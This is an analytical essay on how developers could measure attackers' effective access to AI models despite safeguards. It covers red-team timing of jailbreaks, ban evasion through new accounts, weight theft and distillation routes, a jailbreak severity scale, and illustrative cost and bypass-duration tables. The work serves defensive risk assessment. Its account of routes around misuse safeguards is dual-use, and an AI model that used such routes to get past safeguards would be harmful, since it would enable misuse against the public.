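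Zhang wants evaluators to fix the profile before a test, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could wait for the result and then choose which kind of attacker to consider. If an expert broke the safeguards in seven hours, for example, the developer could say it was only worried about novices. Setting the profile beforehand would make that harder, especially if the developer published it.

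A profile specifies whom the testers should imitate, but someone still has to measure how much access such a person can get.

### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate harm from the effort needed to get past safeguards. The attacker in its example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

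The developer first hires red-teamers and records how long each takes to get a set of harmful requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give). The red-teamers keep their accounts throughout, but every time the system would have banned them, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team could not use.

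The next step is to estimate how many attackers would put up with the delay. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage if an attempt succeeds, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*(*t*), because the same progress now takes longer. The developer calculates *R* once for a world with the protected model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the harm that the model adds.

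For example, suppose that an attacker needs 200 answers from the model, which takes 20 days without safeguards and 80 days with them. Suppose that half of all attackers would spend at least 20 days on the attempt, a tenth would spend at least 80, and anyone who gets the answers has a 10% chance of causing the harm. Among 100 attempts a year, five would succeed with an unprotected model and one with a protected model. If 0.2 attempts a year would have succeeded without the model, the protected model adds 0.8 successes a year, which the developer multiplies by *D*.

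The safeguards in this example work because most attackers give up before breaking them. The estimate therefore depends as much on attackers' patience as on the red-team results, but there is much less evidence about patience. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

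The argument also covers only part of effective access. It assumes that the model can raise the risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm, and that nobody outside the company is likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards. RAND's experts would dispute the second assumption when the outsiders are states. A full safety case would also have to cover theft, hosted fine-tuning and distillation. The method also works poorly where a few answers are enough to do serious damage, because attackers then gain little from patience and developers have little time to react.

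### The jailbreak severity scale

When Fable 5 returned after its withdrawal, Anthropic published a draft of its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which is meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
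- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer may not lower the result but may raise it, for instance if the developer can't fix the problem soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

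That rule gives great weight to the comparison with existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 gave them nothing that weaker models couldn't, so it would presumably be CJS-0 too. If officials believed that the bypass could do more on harder targets, they would have disagreed with Anthropic about the first score, and the scale would not have settled the dispute in June.

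Adding the scores also hides differences between jailbreaks. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability gets the same total as one that scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. The first gives experts a lot of help but is closely held, while the second gives modest help and could be used by many people. A developer might want to respond quickly to both, but in different ways, so it should publish the four scores along with the level.

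Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares scoring jailbreaks with three systems for software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Anthropic's scale is closest to CVSS. Nobody appears to have built an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks, which would need records of how often attackers use known jailbreaks.

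Developers also have an interest in low severity scores. According to AI Frontiers, companies dispute the severity of findings even from well-connected outside testers. An independent scorer would help, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and base its response on that assessment.

Anthropic's draft was not yet an agreed standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it overlaps heavily with Anthropic's. Such a scale will not cover stolen accounts or weights, even if every company adopts it.

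### A simple form for recording access

A developer could combine parts of these methods in a short form that records, for each class of attacker, the highest access level they can reach within their budget, how long the access lasts, and how much ability it gives them. Profiles would define the attackers, attack trees would supply the routes and their costs, and tests would measure both the duration and the ability gained.

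The form below is for the imaginary model in the attack tree example. It uses the budgets of four of RAND's attacker classes, and the other figures are invented.

| Attacker class | Budget | Highest access level within budget | Cheapest route | How long it lasts | Ability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | API with safeguards | Ordinary account | Until the developer closes the account | What every customer gets |
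| Individual professional hacker | $10,000 | API without cyber safeguards | Vetted defender's account | 1 to 6 weeks | Full hacking ability |
| Crime syndicate | $1 million | API without cyber safeguards | Vetted defenders' accounts, one after another | Months or years | Full hacking ability |
| Top-priority state operation | $1 billion | Possession of the weights | Theft | Permanently | Full ability, and the power to retrain the model |

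The hacker and the syndicate reach the same access level, but the syndicate can keep it for much longer. At $5,000 per account, $1 million would pay for 200 accounts. Even if each lasted only a week, the syndicate would have access for almost four years, unless the developer closed the route itself.

The form needs a separate column for ability because a higher access level doesn't always make an attacker more capable. For example, fine-tuning an old, small model may help an attacker less than jailbreaking the newest one. The jailbreak tax belongs in the same column, preferably as a range because it varies with the task.

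Developers could publish a version of this form without describing the routes in enough detail to help attackers. The levels, durations and cost ranges would be enough to show outsiders which attackers each developer expects to stop.

### Why repair time matters: an illustrative example

A working jailbreak posted online would quickly change the amateur's row. It would also change the second row, since the jailbreak route would no longer cost $15,000. The damage would depend largely on how long the jailbreak kept working.

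Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, spread evenly over a year. If its safeguard takes minutes to bypass, 5% of them (50 people) get past it, compared with 0.5% (5 people) if it takes hours. These percentages are invented for illustration.

Now suppose that a bypass of the stronger safeguard becomes public, works for everyone and stays open for 30 days. About 82 people try during that month, and all succeed. Of the 918 who try during the rest of the year, about 5 succeed. The total is about 87, which is more than the weaker safeguard let through when it had no public bypass.

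| Safeguard | Days with a public bypass | People who get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Takes minutes | 0 | 50 |
| Takes hours | 0 | 5 |
| Takes hours | 3 | 13 |
| Takes hours | 30 | 87 |
| Takes minutes | 30 | 128 |

About 2.7 more people get through each day the bypass stays open. After about 17 days, the stronger safeguard does no better than a weaker one with no public bypass. If both safeguards have a public bypass for 30 days, 87 people get through the stronger one and 128 get through the weaker one, so the stronger one is still better but no longer ten times better. A developer that has already made jailbreaks take hours may therefore gain more from finding and fixing public bypasses quickly than from making the safeguard even harder to jailbreak.

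The count of days starts when attackers can first use the bypass, which may be long before the developer learns about it. A company that fixes every reported jailbreak within 24 hours can still leave one open for a month if nobody reports it. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying people who report jailbreaks, and even buying jailbreaks on black markets once they are cheap enough for a novice to buy.

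The example may overstate the harm, because getting past a safeguard is only the beginning of most attacks. If an attacker needs 14 days of access, only the roughly 44 people who start in the first 16 days of the month can finish, instead of 82. If the task takes 60 days, nobody can finish it through this bypass alone, although they keep whatever they have learned. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak for novices whose attempts take a long time. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. If the jailbreak let people cause the harm within days, a month would be too slow.

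The simulation could also understate the harm, because it assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts. News of a working jailbreak may bring back people who had already failed. If the jailbreak appeared halfway through the year, almost 500 people would already have tried and failed. If a fifth of them returned, there would be about 100 more successes.

### False precision

Critics could object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. An estimate of 87 successes, for example, depends on how many people try to misuse a model each year, which nobody knows.

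Giving an estimate as a range shows how uncertain it is. If attackers make between 200 and 5,000 attempts, and between 0.1% and 2% of them succeed, the number of successes is between 0.2 and 100. A range that wide can still be useful. A developer that could tolerate 200 successes would make the same decision anywhere in the range, but one that could tolerate only 10 needs better data before it can decide, and the calculation shows which data. Comparing two safeguards is also more reliable than estimating a total, because when both face the same attackers, the unknown number of attempts cancels out.

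Another response is to use ratings instead of probabilities. Huang and colleagues rate the feasibility of each attack from 0 to 3 and warn readers not to treat the ratings as likelihoods. Such ratings suit a system's weak points, which an auditor can inspect. But they can't be used to calculate how many people a 30-day bypass would let through, and a scale with few steps can hide assumptions just as a precise number can.

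Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right as long as the developer publishes its assumptions, because a developer that makes no estimate still has to decide whether to release its AI model and will rely on a guess that nobody can check. If the developer handles the uncertainty by choosing the worst plausible value for every input, the result can be alarming enough to block safe AI models, and staff may learn to ignore it.

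### Missing routes and combined routes

An attack tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Adding a missing route can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it, so an incomplete tree makes the system look at least as secure as it is. For example, the vendor system in the Mythos Preview case is a route that is easy to leave out.

More testing reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer can therefore treat the cheapest route it knows of as an upper limit on what an attacker has to pay, and plan for someone finding a cheaper one.

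Planning for failure means deciding beforehand what the developer will do if a safeguard stops working. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer simulate a complete collapse of its safeguards before release, practise its response, and restrict access if it can't repair them in time. This works even if nobody predicted how the attacker would get in, because the plan depends on how fast harm would build up. A developer can't restrict access to stolen or published weights, so for those the plan has to rely on measures outside the company, such as fixing vulnerable software before attackers find it.

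Attackers can also combine routes, for example by using a stolen account for distillation. An analyst can include such combinations in an attack tree by connecting its branches. Anthropic's severity scale allows a higher level for jailbreaks that work together. Clymer and colleagues' calculation is poorly suited to combinations because it assumes that attackers send the protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one.

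A more direct test would give a red team a goal and a total budget and let it choose any route and any model. The team could buy resold access if the law and the companies allowed it, and switch services when blocked. The test would produce one price for the whole task instead of separate prices for jailbreaks, accounts and fine-tuning. It would be expensive, and it would still miss whatever the team didn't think of or couldn't legally try, including stealing a login or model weights.

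### Attackers who switch models

A developer that measures access only to its own model may think it has stopped attackers who have just switched to another one. Suppose its safeguards stop 90 of 100 attackers, and 80 of those 90 then succeed with a competitor's model. The developer would count 10 successful attackers, but there are 90 in all. If it halved its count to 5 and the rest switched and succeeded at the same rate, the total would fall only to about 89.

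The leaderboard prices and Zhipu's move away from Fable 5 both suggest that attackers can realistically switch to another developer's model. If so, the first developer's safeguards reduce attackers' ability only by as much as switching does.

Measuring effective access requires filling in the form for an ability, such as hacking, instead of for a model. The entry for an individual hacker would be the most hacking help that $10,000 can buy from any source. No company is well placed to do this, since it would have to attack its competitors' products and publish the results. Government testers and independent groups are better placed because they already test several companies' models.

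### Measures that go out of date

All of these figures can change within weeks if a developer updates its filters, a new attack becomes public, or a better open model appears. A test result should therefore include the date of the test and an expiry date.

How often a developer should test depends on how fast harm builds up. Suppose regular tests are the only way a developer finds out about a public bypass. A bypass would then go unnoticed for about 15 days on average with monthly tests and about 45 with quarterly tests. In the illustrative example above, that delay would allow about 40 additional successes per bypass with monthly tests and about 120 with quarterly tests before the developer starts repairs.

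Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers test continuously for as long as the model is available and also search the internet for new jailbreaks. CNAS wants two US agencies, CAISI and the NSA, to meet with developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are gaining an advantage. Monthly testing is unrealistic for weight theft because each simulated break-in is a major project. A developer could instead repeat the assessment when its systems change or after an incident at another company.

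### Total access or added risk

Anyone measuring effective access must also choose between total access, which is everything an attacker can do with a model, and added risk (what the NTIA calls marginal risk), which excludes help that attackers could get elsewhere.

Moonshot's hacking test shows how much it matters whether we measure a model's total ability or what it adds to other models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a strong hacking tool by total ability, but by added ability it contributes nothing beyond DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did better on the test. Clymer and colleagues' calculation and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss both measure added risk.

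Added risk is the better guide to a single decision, such as whether to block a release or withdraw a product. Either step harms honest users, and it achieves little if attackers can download something equally good. This point was the strongest part of Anthropic's argument against withdrawing Fable 5.

But small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose the best free model solves 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and five developers in turn each publish a free model that solves 4 percentage points more than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully report a small added risk, even though together they have raised the figure from 60% to 80%. Comparing every release with the best free model from a fixed date, as well as with the current best, would reveal the total increase.

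The baseline is also hard to define. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this an open question that may need common practices across the industry. Zhang warns that comparisons of added risk can mislead without an agreed baseline. Developers who choose their own baseline can make a model look harmless by comparing it with the most dangerous alternative they can find.

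The baseline should depend on the attacker too. If an amateur can't run a very large open model or find a hosted copy without safeguards, the realistic alternative is a smaller model, so a jailbroken commercial model adds more. A state can run the largest open models, so the same jailbreak adds less. The figures for the commercial model and the baseline should also both describe effective access. Comparing a hosted model that refuses dangerous requests with an open model whose refusals have been removed would make the hosted model look safer than it is against anyone who can jailbreak it.

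Total access matters more than added risk to people who have to prepare for attacks. A hospital needs to know what AI-assisted hackers can do, whichever company's model they use, and so does a government planning its defences. A developer deciding about one release needs both figures, because added risk shows what the release would change and total access shows how dangerous the situation already is.
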